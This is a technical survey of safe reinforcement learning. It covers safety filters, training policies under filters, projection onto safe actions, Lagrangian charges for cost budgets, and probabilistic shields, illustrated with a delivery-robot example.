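Corsi and colleagues use intersection and dead-end removal to protect a simulated vehicle that has five speeds and 17 steering rates and is subject to small disturbances. The learned policy has access to the whole map, but the filter has access only to a square area around the vehicle. They divide this square into a grid and compute one filter in advance for each cell. The coarsest grid needs 400 filters, one per cell, whereas preparing one for every combination of obstacles would require 2⁴⁰⁰. They also treat everything beyond the square as forbidden, and keep using the old filter until the new one covers the vehicle's current state.

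The advance computation took just over 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Corsi and colleagues then compared their updates with full recomputation on 70 random navigation problems. Updating was almost always faster, and the fivefold advantage came on the finest grid. The precomputed filters have already deleted many transitions, so each round of removal has fewer to check. Some updates still averaged a few seconds, which is too slow for a real robot that had to act every 0.1 seconds, the time step of the vehicle's model.

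The exactness also applies only to the grid model. To stay sound, the grid must overestimate where the vehicle might end up, so the filter can block actions that are actually safe. A finer grid recovers some of these actions but takes longer to compute. The vehicle never collided, but it sometimes got stuck, which an avoidance constraint permits.

The computation needed for a filter grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a single filter for many vehicles is often infeasible. Brorholt and colleagues study a platoon of ten cars and compute a separate filter for each car they control. No car can guarantee on its own that the car behind will not hit it, so they compute each filter under the assumption that the car behind keeps its distance, which that car's own filter guarantees. The last car needs no such assumption, so the designer can start there and work forward. Across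 their two case studies, this approach cut the computing time from hours to seconds. The filters are sound, but each one covers only part of the traffic, so together they may block combinations of actions that a joint filter would allow. Brorholt and colleagues also train the cars' policies one after another, which they say is in general suboptimal.

### Training the policy under the filter

A filter leaves open which of the allowed actions the robot should take. To answer that, the designer can train the policy with the filter in place. The policy proposes an action a, the filter φ turns it into a safe action φ(s, a), and the policy receives the reward and the next state that follow from the action actually taken. In this filtered world, the optimal value V satisfies

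V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. In the original world with only safe actions, it satisfies

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

The filter outputs a safe action for every proposal, and a maximally permissive filter leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The two maxima are therefore taken over the same executed actions, so the equations are identical. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the best value in the filtered world equals the best value any safe policy can achieve. This is the core of the proof by Oh and colleagues that training under a perfect filter loses no performance in the long run.

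The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. Corsi and colleagues substitute the allowed action nearest to the proposed one, note that this does not guarantee long-run optimality, and call the choice of the best substitute an open problem. For a policy trained under the filter, the choice of substitute does not affect the optimum, because the policy can propose the best safe action itself, but it may affect how quickly training reaches that optimum.

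With exact composition, this lets a designer add avoidance constraints one at a time and still reach the joint optimum. After each new rule, the designer updates the filter and trains the policy under it until the policy is optimal. The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect and does not change during training, every training run starts in the largest safe set, transition probabilities and rewards stay constant over time, and rewards are bounded. It also assumes that the learning algorithm's usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold under the filter.

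The perfect filter is the hardest of these to obtain. Computing it exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the tasks in the experiments by Oh and colleagues have at least 40. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate which states are safe, and a fallback policy meant to keep the system safe. One of their filters uses the estimate directly. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the simulated car comes to a stop, since a stopped car is safe.

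They tested both filters in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a car drives to a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. The other task is to drive fast around a circle inside a walled square. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps per run on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The comparison included the same learning algorithm without a filter, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), Achiam and colleagues' method for budget constraints.

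| Method | Violations during training | Return, goal task | Return, circle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation filter | None | Matches or exceeds no filter | Highest |
| Estimate filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter or with CPO | Matches or exceeds no filter | Similar to no filter |
| No filter | Second most on goal, most on circle | High | Below the simulation filter |
| CPO | Most on goal, second most on circle | Much lower | Very low |

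CPO converges much later than the other methods, so these step limits put it at a disadvantage. When Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence, it matched the others on the goal task. On the circle task, it reached about the same return as training without a filter, which was still lower than the return with the simulation filter.

The results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it directly, because nobody computed the best safe return for either task and neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The simulation filter may block safe actions, and the estimate filter lets some unsafe ones through. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy took another 2 million steps to train, at least 13 times as many as the task policy. This extra training matters more when a designer adds constraints repeatedly, because each new failure set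 requires a new filter.

### Overriding the old policy without retraining

Oh and colleagues note that one filter can serve any number of tasks, as long as the transition probabilities and the failure set stay the same. If the failure set changes, the policy usually needs retraining as well, unless it was optimal and already meets the new constraint.

A designer might instead leave the policy alone and let the new filter override it. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for handing over an order, discounted by γ = 0.95 per move. The short route takes 10 moves, so it is worth 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. The city then closes a corner on that route. The best remaining route takes 14 moves and is worth 0.95¹⁴ = 0.488, so the closure causes an unavoidable loss of 0.111.

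With the old policy and a new filter, the robot drives up to the closed corner and tries to enter it, but the filter makes it step back. The old policy then selects the short route again, and the filter turns the robot back again. Every move is safe, but the robot never delivers the order, so it earns 0 instead of the 0.488 it could have earned. In the plaza example, the same kind of repair lost only 7.3 out of 72.9 because the substitute happened to be an alley that led to the customer.

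Retraining under the filter avoids the loop because it lowers the value of the state just before the corner, then the value of the state before that, until the longer route has the higher value at the point where the two routes split. A closure only removes options, so each state's old value is an upper bound on its new value, and a planner can start from the old values and work downward.

Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy that didn't account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions and oscillated as the filter kept overriding it. Overrides can also be disruptive in themselves. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe filters that stop a robot completely when a collision is possible. The robot may brake abruptly and take a long time to resume its task. To reduce these stops, they check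 a proposed action for its whole duration before the robot begins it. If the action might trigger an emergency stop, they either try random alternatives until one passes the check or steer the robot toward a safe point near its intended destination. In their tests, this produced policies that performed well with few emergency stops and no safety violations.

### Choosing the nearest safe action

When actions are continuous, such as a speed or a motor power, many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which is called projection. Filters that use control barrier functions, which slow a system down as it nears the edge of a known safe set, often work this way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that projection is generally not optimal for a policy that learned without it.

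Suppose a robot gives power x to its wheels and y to its arm, and the battery overheats if x + y exceeds 2. The long-run value of an action is 10 − 4(x − 2)² − (y − 2)², so without the limit the robot would choose x = 2 and y = 2. Projection picks the nearest safe action, x = 1 and y = 1, which has a value of 5. The best safe action is x = 1.6 and y = 0.4, with a value of 6.8. Projection does worse because it cuts power to the wheels and the arm equally, even though the same cut loses four times as much value at the wheels.

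Gros and colleagues instead choose the safe action with the highest action value, which is the expected total reward from taking an action now and acting optimally afterward. They prove that this is optimal if the action values are correct for the problem with the safety limit in force. Values learned before the limit was added are not sufficient. In the plaza example, the old action value of heading for the plaza's corner is 81, so a robot that relies on it still chooses the corner over Main Street after the closure. With the plaza closed, the correct value is 65.6, below Main Street's 72.9.

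Many training methods adjust the policy directly by following the gradient of its value, and they need a correction when a projection is in place. At x = 1 and y = 1, an extra unit of power gains 8 in the wheels and 2 in the arm, but the limit prevents the robot from increasing both. Gros and colleagues derive a matrix that keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the limit. Here that part shifts power from the arm to the wheels. Following it leads to x = 1.6 and y = 0.4, where an extra unit gains 3.2 in either motor, so no further shift helps.

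*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a projection. The designer can treat the projection as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do with their filters, or make it the policy's last layer so that gradients pass through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal values under mild assumptions, so the choice affects only how well training works.

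Projection can make training difficult because it turns many different proposals into the same action. In the battery example, proposals of 2 units per motor and 3 units per motor both become 1 unit per motor. They earn the same reward, so the learner gets no indication that 2 is closer to the limit than 3. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. When the projection is a layer of the policy, the gradient along the direction between these proposals is zero. When it is part of the environment, the learner estimates the effect from experience. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was in the policy, but with suitable remedies that version matched or outperformed the one with projection in the environment across a range of tasks.

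A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Under a maximally permissive filter, this penalty leaves the optimum unchanged, because an optimal policy can propose only safe actions and never incur it. Thumm and colleagues found a fixed penalty for each emergency stop much harder to use. On one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 did not reduce the number of stops, while with a penalty of 0.1 the robot learned to avoid stops above all else and its performance collapsed. Their filter checks for collisions more often than the policy chooses actions, so a moving obstacle can trigger a stop in the middle of an action. The best policy may therefore include some stops, and then the penalty changes which policy is best.

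### Filters that block too much

A filter that blocks some safe actions keeps the robot safe but can put the joint optimum out of reach, however long the training lasts. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, bound the loss for their own training method. A backup policy takes over whenever the learner proposes an action that looks too risky, and the learner experiences this as the end of the run, with a reward of −1. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

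V(π*) − V(π) ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

Here π* is the best safe policy, π is the learned policy, P is the probability that the filter would override π* at some point, and ε is the error left over from training. The learned policy can later run without the filter, and its chance of failure is at most that of the backup policy plus ε.

With γ = 0.95, the factor 2/(1 − γ) is 40 and the highest possible value is 20. If the filter would override the best safe policy on 1% of runs, the loss from over-caution is at most 0.4, or 2% of the highest possible value. If it would do so on half of all runs, the bound is 20, which guarantees nothing. The share of actions that a filter blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much value is lost. Blocking most actions loses nothing if the best safe policy never uses them, but blocking just one, such as crossing a bridge on the only safe route, can lose everything.

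Over-caution also accumulates as the designer adds rules. If ten filters would each override the best joint policy on 1% of runs, together they could override it on up to 10%, or more if intersecting the filters creates new dead ends. Maximally permissive filters don't have this problem, because their exact composition allows every action the best joint policy uses.

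## Adding a limit on average cost

A safety filter cannot enforce a limit on average cost because it checks one action at a time, and no single market crossing breaks a limit on the average number of crossings. The linear program enforces such limits exactly, but only for a finite model with known probabilities. For a network trained by trial and error, designers usually search for the program's multipliers by experiment. They use the multipliers to penalize the policy for each unit of cost, check whether it stays within its limits, and adjust the multipliers.

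### Training with adjustable charges

The Lagrangian combines the value of a policy π with its costs:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − Σ λₖ (Cₖ(π) − dₖ)

Here Cₖ(π) is the expected total of cost k, dₖ is its budget and λₖ is its multiplier, or charge. If the charges are fixed, the budgets only contribute a constant. Maximizing L is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − Σ λₖ cₖ, and any standard algorithm can work on it. Primal-dual training alternates between the policy and the charges:

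1. Start with the old charges for the old budgets and a charge of zero for the new one.
2. Train the policy on the reward minus the charges.
3. Run the policy and measure each cost.
4. Replace each λₖ with max(0, λₖ + η (Cₖ − dₖ)), where η is a step size. This raises the charge on a violated budget and lowers the charge on a slack one, but never below zero.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 adjusts the charges to lower the dual's upper bound on the joint optimum. The bound is convex in the charges, and its slope in λₖ is dₖ − Cₖ, so the measured violation determines whether to raise or lower λₖ.

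Keeping the old charges saves work. Paternain and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed for a given accuracy is at most proportional to the squared distance between the starting charges and the optimal ones. In the three-route problem, the optimal charges are 6 for the market and 4 for the hospital. The squared distance to them is 52 from zero and 32 from the old charges of 2 and 0, so the upper bound on the number of updates falls by more than a third.

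Training the policy to convergence before every update takes a lot of computation, so designers often update the policy and the charges in parallel, with the policy changing faster. This can make training oscillate, because the charge keeps rising while the policy is slow to react, and the policy then overreacts to a charge that has become too high. One remedy is to set each charge with a PID controller, which responds to the current violation, its running total and its trend. This does not always keep the cost within the limit. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a simulated humanoid with a cost limit of 25, in which the average cost was 36.5, with a standard deviation of 50.3.

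### When the tightest bound equals the joint optimum

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the joint optimum. Paternain and colleagues prove that it is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every budget. A designer who adds budgets one at a time has to check the second condition for the whole list, since there may be no policy that stays strictly within two budgets at once, even if each can be met that way separately. An avoidance constraint written as a budget of zero never meets the condition, because no policy can have a negative total cost. A filter suits such a constraint better, and the designer can train with charges while the filter is in place.

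The theorem covers all possible policies, whereas a network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for every policy, some setting of the network's weights comes within ε of it, where ε is the total difference in action probabilities in any state. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual solution for the network then falls short of the joint optimum by at most

(R + C Σ λₖ) ε / (1 − γ)

where R and C are the largest reward and the largest cost per step, and the λₖ are the optimal multipliers for slightly tighter budgets. The three-route problem has one decision per delivery, so the discount factor drops out. The bound is (10 + 2)ε with the market budget alone and (10 + 10)ε with both budgets. Each added budget can therefore loosen the guarantee for the same network. In a long task with γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) makes the bound a hundred times larger.

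Many networks used in practice don't satisfy the assumption. Paternain and colleagues note that for continuous actions, the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A budget often requires a mix of distinct actions, but such a network can't represent, for example, an even mix of steering left and steering right around an obstacle, because a bell curve centered between the two puts most of its probability on driving straight ahead.

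Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a grid with two bridges. The shorter route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent has to avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly after each change in the charges, the gap effectively vanished. When they took only a single step of policy training per update, the gap shrank more slowly and would only get close to zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases. When they then forced the policy to treat groups of neighboring cells alike, larger groups gave a larger gap. With the largest groups, the agent didn't learn a successful policy.

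The gap can also be positive when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must meet its requirements in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a two-state model. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step at its workplace but must also spend some time at an inspection point. At work, it can either stay or attempt a visit, which succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After a visit, it returns to work. With γ = 0.5 and a required discounted total of 0.1 inspection steps, the paper's formulas give a best value of 1.727 and a lowest upper bound of 1.755.

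The reason is that the reward and the requirement have different worst cases. The reward is lowest when visits succeed often, because they take the robot away from work, and the inspection time is lowest when visits rarely succeed. No single set of transition probabilities produces both minimums, so the proof that averages occupancy measures fails. The result also depends on which policies are allowed. Ma and colleagues consider policies that randomize afresh at every step. If the robot instead chooses at random at the start of each run, attempting visits at every opportunity on 45% of runs and never on the rest, it meets the requirement and its value is 1.755. Ma and colleagues cite a proof that the gap is zero, but it covers a different class of policies from theirs.

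Their own method trains the policy to reduce a constraint violation when there is one and to increase reward otherwise, without using multipliers. It keeps the best policy so far that meets every constraint within a tolerance. In a small grid world where the robot might slip, it learned a longer, safe path, while a version that ignored the uncertainty learned the shortest path. The bound on the method's error grows with the amount of uncertainty, so it is not guaranteed to find the joint optimum either.

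### Freezing an old charge

When adding a second limit, many designers unknowingly leave the existing penalty fixed and tune only the new one, because they wrote the old penalty into the reward function and now treat it as part of the task.

In the three-route problem, the market budget alone has a multiplier of 2. Suppose the designer freezes this charge, adds the hospital budget and tunes only the hospital charge t. After charges, the routes earn:

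| Route | Earnings after charges | Market crossings | Hospital passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 2 = 8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8 − t | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 |

No value of t keeps the robot within both limits. If t is positive, A is the only best route, so the robot crosses the market on every delivery, although the limit is half. If t is zero, A and B tie, and the robot can mix them in any proportion. But the limits allow A on at most 50% of deliveries and B on at most 20%, so at least 30% have to take C. The robot never chooses C, because A always earns 8 after charges.

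A designer who monitors only the new constraint can easily miss that adding it has broken an earlier one that the policy used to meet. At any positive t the robot never passes the hospital, so the hospital budget looks slack and the update rule lowers t. But even if the robot uses the whole hospital budget, at least 80% of deliveries still cross the market.

The market charge has to rise from 2 to 6. In general, designers have to let all the multipliers change each time they add a budget, including the multipliers for unchanged budgets. The old values are still a good place to start the search.

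### Choosing among tied policies

Even the right charges of 6 and 4 leave all three routes tied, so training could settle on the wrong policy, such as always taking A.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows how common this problem is. In its smallest example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return to the base. An optimal policy chooses between its two options with equal probability in every state. The optimal multipliers are both 1, but they give the agent the same reward in every state, so every policy is optimal for the Lagrangian. With other multipliers, unless ties between options remain, the agent either stays at one site forever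 or spends half its time at the base, and neither behavior meets both requirements.

Whenever a budget forces the optimal policy to randomize, at least two policies tie under the optimal charges. This is because the problem with fixed charges is an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize.

A designer therefore can't stop primal-dual training and deploy the latest policy. The policies produced during training may meet the limits on average even though each one breaks a limit. Choosing among all of them at random would work, but storing every network is impractical, and averaging the networks' weights is not the same as averaging the policies.

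Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the multipliers to the state. During training, they sample many combinations of multipliers and train one network to choose the best action for each combination. After deployment, they keep updating the multipliers from the costs the agent incurs, and the network uses the current multipliers to choose actions.

On the three routes, suppose the charges start at 6 and 4, the step size is 1, and the robot breaks ties in alphabetical order. It takes A. The market charge rises by 1 − 0.5 to 6.5, and the hospital charge falls by 0.2 to 3.8. After charges, A now earns 3.5, B earns 4.2 and C earns 4, so the next delivery takes B. That lowers the market charge to 6 and raises the hospital charge to 4.6, and the robot returns to A. The first ten deliveries are

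A, B, A, C, A, B, A, C, A, C

and the charges are then back at 6 and 4, so the pattern repeats. It matches the optimal mix of 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. The network never has to randomize, because the changing charges tell it when to switch.

The charges record past violations. With a step size of 1, the market charge equals its starting value plus the number of crossings over budget so far, as long as it has never been cut off at zero. A robot that starts with a charge of zero therefore goes six crossings over budget before the charge reaches 6. A step size of 2 would reduce this to three, but the charges would swing more widely. Starting from charges estimated in advance avoids most of the initial violation.

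Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average costs meet their limits with probability one, and that the average reward falls short of the joint optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy keeps every average cost strictly below its limit, and that the network has learned the best policy for every combination of charges. It also assumes that the costs measured between updates are unbiased estimates of the long-run costs, but a version in the appendix relaxes this last assumption.

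They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, the agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. It had no other reward to maximize, so the result supports the guarantee about the limits but not the one about optimality. In the smaller example with two sites, they compared the method with ordinary primal-dual training, which had to relearn its policy each time the charges required a switch. In one case it switched about 8,000 training runs late. As a result, its temporary violations were larger than the method's.

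### Adapting a policy that breaks the new limit

Primal-dual training does not limit how much the policy changes between updates. Several other methods move an existing policy in small, controlled steps. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) surveys these methods and points out that, like primal-dual methods, they measure safety by expected cumulative cost.

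Later methods followed the pattern of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes each CPO update as a small optimization problem. The algorithm uses data from the current policy to estimate how a change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward that meets the cost limit and stays within a trust region, a set of policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones. The estimates have the correct value and slope at the current policy but become less reliable farther away, so the steps have to be small.

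When a designer adds a constraint to a trained policy, a single update may be too small to meet it. Sun and colleagues point out that CPO's problem has a solution only if the trust region contains a policy that meets the limit. Suppose the robot is passing the hospital on half its deliveries when the city imposes the limit of one in five. If an update can change each route's share by at most 0.1, it can lower the hospital route's share only to 0.4, which is still above the limit of 0.2. CPO has a separate recovery procedure for this case.

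Other methods need a policy that is already safe. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) projects each update onto a set of safe changes to the network's weights. If the starting policy is safe and the projection always has a solution, every later policy is safe too. This suits a designer who wants to improve a policy without breaking its existing constraints, but the guarantee doesn't apply if the starting policy violates a newly added constraint.

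An alternative is to reduce the violation gradually. *CSPO* (2026) considers updates that shrink the violation to at most a fraction σ of its current size. With σ = 0.5, the hospital share would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, then to 0.275, and approach 0.2. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) also aims for incremental progress. It first computes improved action probabilities, ignoring what the network can represent, by solving a problem whose solutions are guaranteed to move toward the feasible set. It then trains the network to imitate the result. The paper proves that this class of methods converges to the safe set, and reports that even its simplest algorithm matches or beats highly tuned baselines in difficult environments. Stability improves most early in training, when the policy has little information about where the limits lie. Convergence to the safe set does not guarantee the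 joint optimum, since the set also contains cautious policies with low rewards.

#### Penalties that begin at the limit

Sun and colleagues' method, feasible constraint policy optimization (FCPO), lets an update miss the limit but subtracts a penalty for the remaining violation:

penalty = σ Σ max(0, Cₖ − dₖ)

Here σ is a fixed weight for all constraints. Any policy can now be the starting point, and policies within the limits are not penalized. FCPO keeps CPO's trust region and splits each update into three easier problems, which adjust the policy, the allowed violation and the multipliers in turn.

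Sun and colleagues prove that the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one if σ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. A weight that meets this condition may become too small when a constraint is added. In the three-route problem, a weight of 5 is enough for the market budget alone, whose multiplier is 2. With both budgets, moving a delivery from C to A gains 6 and adds a penalty of 5. The robot then takes A on 80% of deliveries and B on 20%, so it breaks the market limit again. Any weight above 6 prevents this.

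They compared FCPO with four other methods on eight simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the average reward and cost for CPO and FCPO.

| Task | CPO reward | CPO cost | FCPO reward | FCPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 87.0 | 15.0 | 96.2 | 13.7 |
| CarCircle | 37.3 | 64.7 | 38.7 | 16.1 |
| PointGoal | 20.0 | 26.5 | 21.3 | 29.8 |
| CarGoal | 22.5 | 30.3 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
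| Ant | 3,031 | 14.3 | 3,336 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,844 | 21.0 | 3,053 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 39.5 | 26.7 | 147.4 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 | 0.2 | 6,620 | 5.9 |

FCPO earned a higher reward than CPO on every task and met the limit on six tasks, while CPO met it on four. On the two goal tasks, FCPO exceeded the limit by more than CPO did. CPO took 22–32% longer to run because it computes a large matrix at each update.

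Each result in the table comes from a model trained with one random seed and evaluated with ten, so the reported spread doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. CPO and another method, P3O, have identical CarCircle results, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. Sun and colleagues also turned off the policies' randomness for the evaluation. On PointCircle, this roughly doubled FCPO's reward, from about 47 in training to 96. Since budgets often require randomization, removing it may also substantially change the costs of a policy that stayed within the limit during training.

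Changing σ from 5 to 40 had little effect. On Swimmer, for example, the reward stayed between 125 and 127. But each task has only one cost limit, so this test does not cover the case where a second constraint raises the multiplier on the first.

#### Penalties that begin before the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a penalty with a sharp corner at the limit makes training unstable. Their method, IP3O, gives the policy a small bonus for staying below the limit and turns it smoothly into a penalty above it. If x is the excess over the limit, the penalty is a weight η times

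x when x ≥ 0, and α (exp(x/α) − 1) when x < 0

The bonus levels off at ηα, which is meant to keep the policy from becoming too cautious.

IP3O does not always have the same solution as the constrained problem when η is at least the largest multiplier, although Hazra and colleagues state that it does. The bonus also rewards the policy for staying further below the limit than necessary. In a problem like the three routes, with a multiplier of λ, the policy stays α ln(η/λ) below the limit. For η = 8 and α = 0.1, the robot takes A on 47% of deliveries instead of 50% and B on 13% instead of 20%, which lowers its value from 7.8 to 7.35. The error bound in a separate theorem of the same work includes a term for each constraint that grows with α, so the possible loss accumulates as a designer adds constraints. The margin can still be useful if the measured costs are noisy.

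IP3O had the lowest total violations on two of three sets of simulated tasks, again with a limit of 25. On the third set, which used a small α of 0.1, it came close to the best method. In further tests on two running robots, α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, while α = 0.5 controlled the cost with a reasonable reward.

The two sets of experiments gave different results for FOCOPS, a faster relative of CPO. Hazra and colleagues report that it had difficulty finding a policy within the limit on Ant and HalfCheetah. Sun and colleagues measured average costs of 13.9 and 0.5 for it on tasks with the same robots and the same limit. Rankings of these methods evidently depend on tuning and evaluation. Both groups trained their policies under the limit from the start, and neither added it to a policy that had already learned the task. The argument that a method like FCPO has an advantage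 in that situation is therefore based more on its design than on its test results.

### Changing a limit and adding a new cost

A designer who expects a limit to change can make it an input to the network. The network is then trained on many sampled limits and learns a suitable policy for each. With the market limit at 0.5 and a hospital limit h of up to 0.5, the best shares of A, B and C are 0.5, h and 0.5 − h. If the city raises h from 0.2 to 0.3, a network that has learned this rule can respond at once, and the value rises from 7.8 to 8.2. The rule may not apply outside the range of limits used in training. At h = 0.6, it would give C a share of −0.1.

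The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues achieves the same flexibility with a network that takes only the charges as inputs. The limits enter through the update rule after deployment. Raising h to 0.3 leaves the optimal charges at 6 and 4 and changes only the updates. The hospital charge now rises by 0.7 instead of 0.8 after each pass and falls by 0.3 instead of 0.2 after each delivery without a pass, so the robot chooses B more often. The network needs no retraining as long as its training covered the charges that the new limits require.

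A new kind of cost is different because the network has no input for it and was never trained to trade it against reward. Changing the old limits may not help. Suppose a fourth route, D, has the same market and hospital costs as A but earns 9, which is 1 less. A network trained on those costs gains nothing by choosing D over A, whatever the limits or charges. The operator then finds that A climbs a steep hill that wears out the battery, and limits the climb to 10% of deliveries. The best mix is now 10% A, 40% D, 20% B and 30% C, with a value of 7.4. If the designer only lowers the old network's market limit to 0.1, the robot replaces the lost trips on A with C, and the value is 5.4.

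Reaching 7.4 requires retraining with the new cost, but the designer can start from the charge-based network and add an input for the hill charge. When that charge is zero, the hill doesn't affect the reward after charges, so the old network's choices are still correct. The retraining has to cover positive hill charges, in every combination with the market and hospital charges that the robot might encounter.

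## Adding a limit on the probability of failure

Suppose a city lets a robot fail on at most 10% of deliveries, where failing means entering a forbidden state at any point. A designer can turn this limit into a budget by assigning a cost of 1 to only the first failure in each delivery. Without discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure, so training with multipliers can search for the best policy as before. But the policy may exceed the limit during training. Filters prevent this for avoidance constraints, so a designer might want one for a probability limit too.

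A filter that limits the probability of failure is harder to build than one that forbids failure entirely. A filter that forbids failure can check each action by where it could lead. But if the limit is 10%, a risky action may be acceptable only because the policy avoids risks in other possible futures, including ones that the current run never reaches.

### Two bike lanes and one limit

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-state model to show the difficulty. The version below turns the states into places on a delivery route and adds rewards.

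The next order is equally likely to come from the north or the south of the city. In either area, the robot can take the footpath or the bike lane. Entering a bike lane counts as a failure, and the city allows this on at most half of all deliveries. In the north, the footpath earns 8 and the bike lane 9. In the south, the footpath earns 4 and the bike lane 10.

| Where the robot uses the bike lane | Probability of failure | Value |
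|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 6 |
| North only | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| South only | 0.5 | 9 |
| Both sides | 1 | 9.5 |

The joint optimum is 9. A filter may allow the bike lane in the north or in the south, but if it allows both, a policy can fail on every delivery.

### Why no filter can be both safe and maximally permissive

A filter is safe if it turns every policy into one that meets the limit. It is maximally permissive if it leaves every policy that already meets the limit unchanged. With a limit of zero, the usual filter for avoidance constraints has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no filter has both.

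The bike lanes are such a model for a limit of 0.5. Suppose a filter with both properties exists, and we run it on the policy that uses both lanes. The order comes from the north, and the policy proposes the bike lane.

If the filter blocks this, it also blocks the policy that uses the bike lane only in the north, because the two policies act the same on a northern delivery. But the north-only policy meets the limit, so the filter is not maximally permissive.

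If the filter allows it, the filter has to block the bike lane in the south, or the robot would fail on every delivery. But then the filter also blocks the policy that uses the bike lane only in the south, which meets the limit too. Either way, the filter lacks one of the two properties.

Other limits need only a small change to the model. For a limit of 0.1, 80% of orders would come from the city center, where there is no bike lane, and 10% from each side.

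The proof assumes the filter has access only to the current run and the proposed choice. A program that could inspect the whole policy could tell the three policies apart, but it would be checking a particular policy rather than filtering any policy it is given.

### Assuming the best or the worst about other branches

Since the filter can't observe the other branches, it has to assume something about them. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic filter, which assumes the policy acts as safely as possible there, and a pessimistic one, which assumes it acts as dangerously as possible.

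Let m(s) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s, and m(s, d) the lowest after making choice d there. The optimistic filter keeps a running total of the risk the policy has added:

added risk = Σ P(hₖ) [m(sₖ, dₖ) − m(sₖ)]

Here sₖ and dₖ are the state and choice at step k, and P(hₖ) is the probability of the path that led there. The filter allows a choice as long as the total stays within the limit minus m(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. In the north, the bike lane adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is just within the limit. The same is true in the south, so the filter allows both lanes and the robot can fail on every delivery.

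The pessimistic filter instead adds up how much the policy's choices have lowered the highest possible probability of failure. It allows risks once this total is large enough to guarantee that the policy stays within the limit. In the bike lane model, the highest possible probability is 1, so the policy has to lower it by 0.5 first. Taking a bike lane doesn't lower it, so the filter blocks both lanes. The value is then 6, 3 below the joint optimum.

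Both filters work well when the risks come one after another. In another example from Heck and colleagues, the last of three steps always carries a 10% risk, and the policy can choose a safe action or a 10% risk at each of the first two. The probability of failure is 0.1 with no extra risks, 0.19 with one and 0.271 with both, so a limit of 0.2 allows one extra risk. If the policy proposes both, the optimistic filter allows the first and blocks the second, while the pessimistic filter blocks the first and allows the second. The probability of failure is 0.19 in both cases. A filter can account for earlier risks in the current run, but it has no record of what the policy would have done on the other side of the city.

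In general, the optimistic filter never changes a policy that meets the limit, so it never blocks the best one. The pessimistic filter makes every policy meet the limit but may block the best one.

### Saturated filters and the order of permissions

Heck and colleagues call a safe filter saturated if allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. They prove that every model has at least one such filter, and most have many. For the bike lanes, there is one for every number p between 0 and 1. It lets the robot use the northern lane with probability up to p and the southern lane with probability up to 1 − p, so the total probability of failure is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

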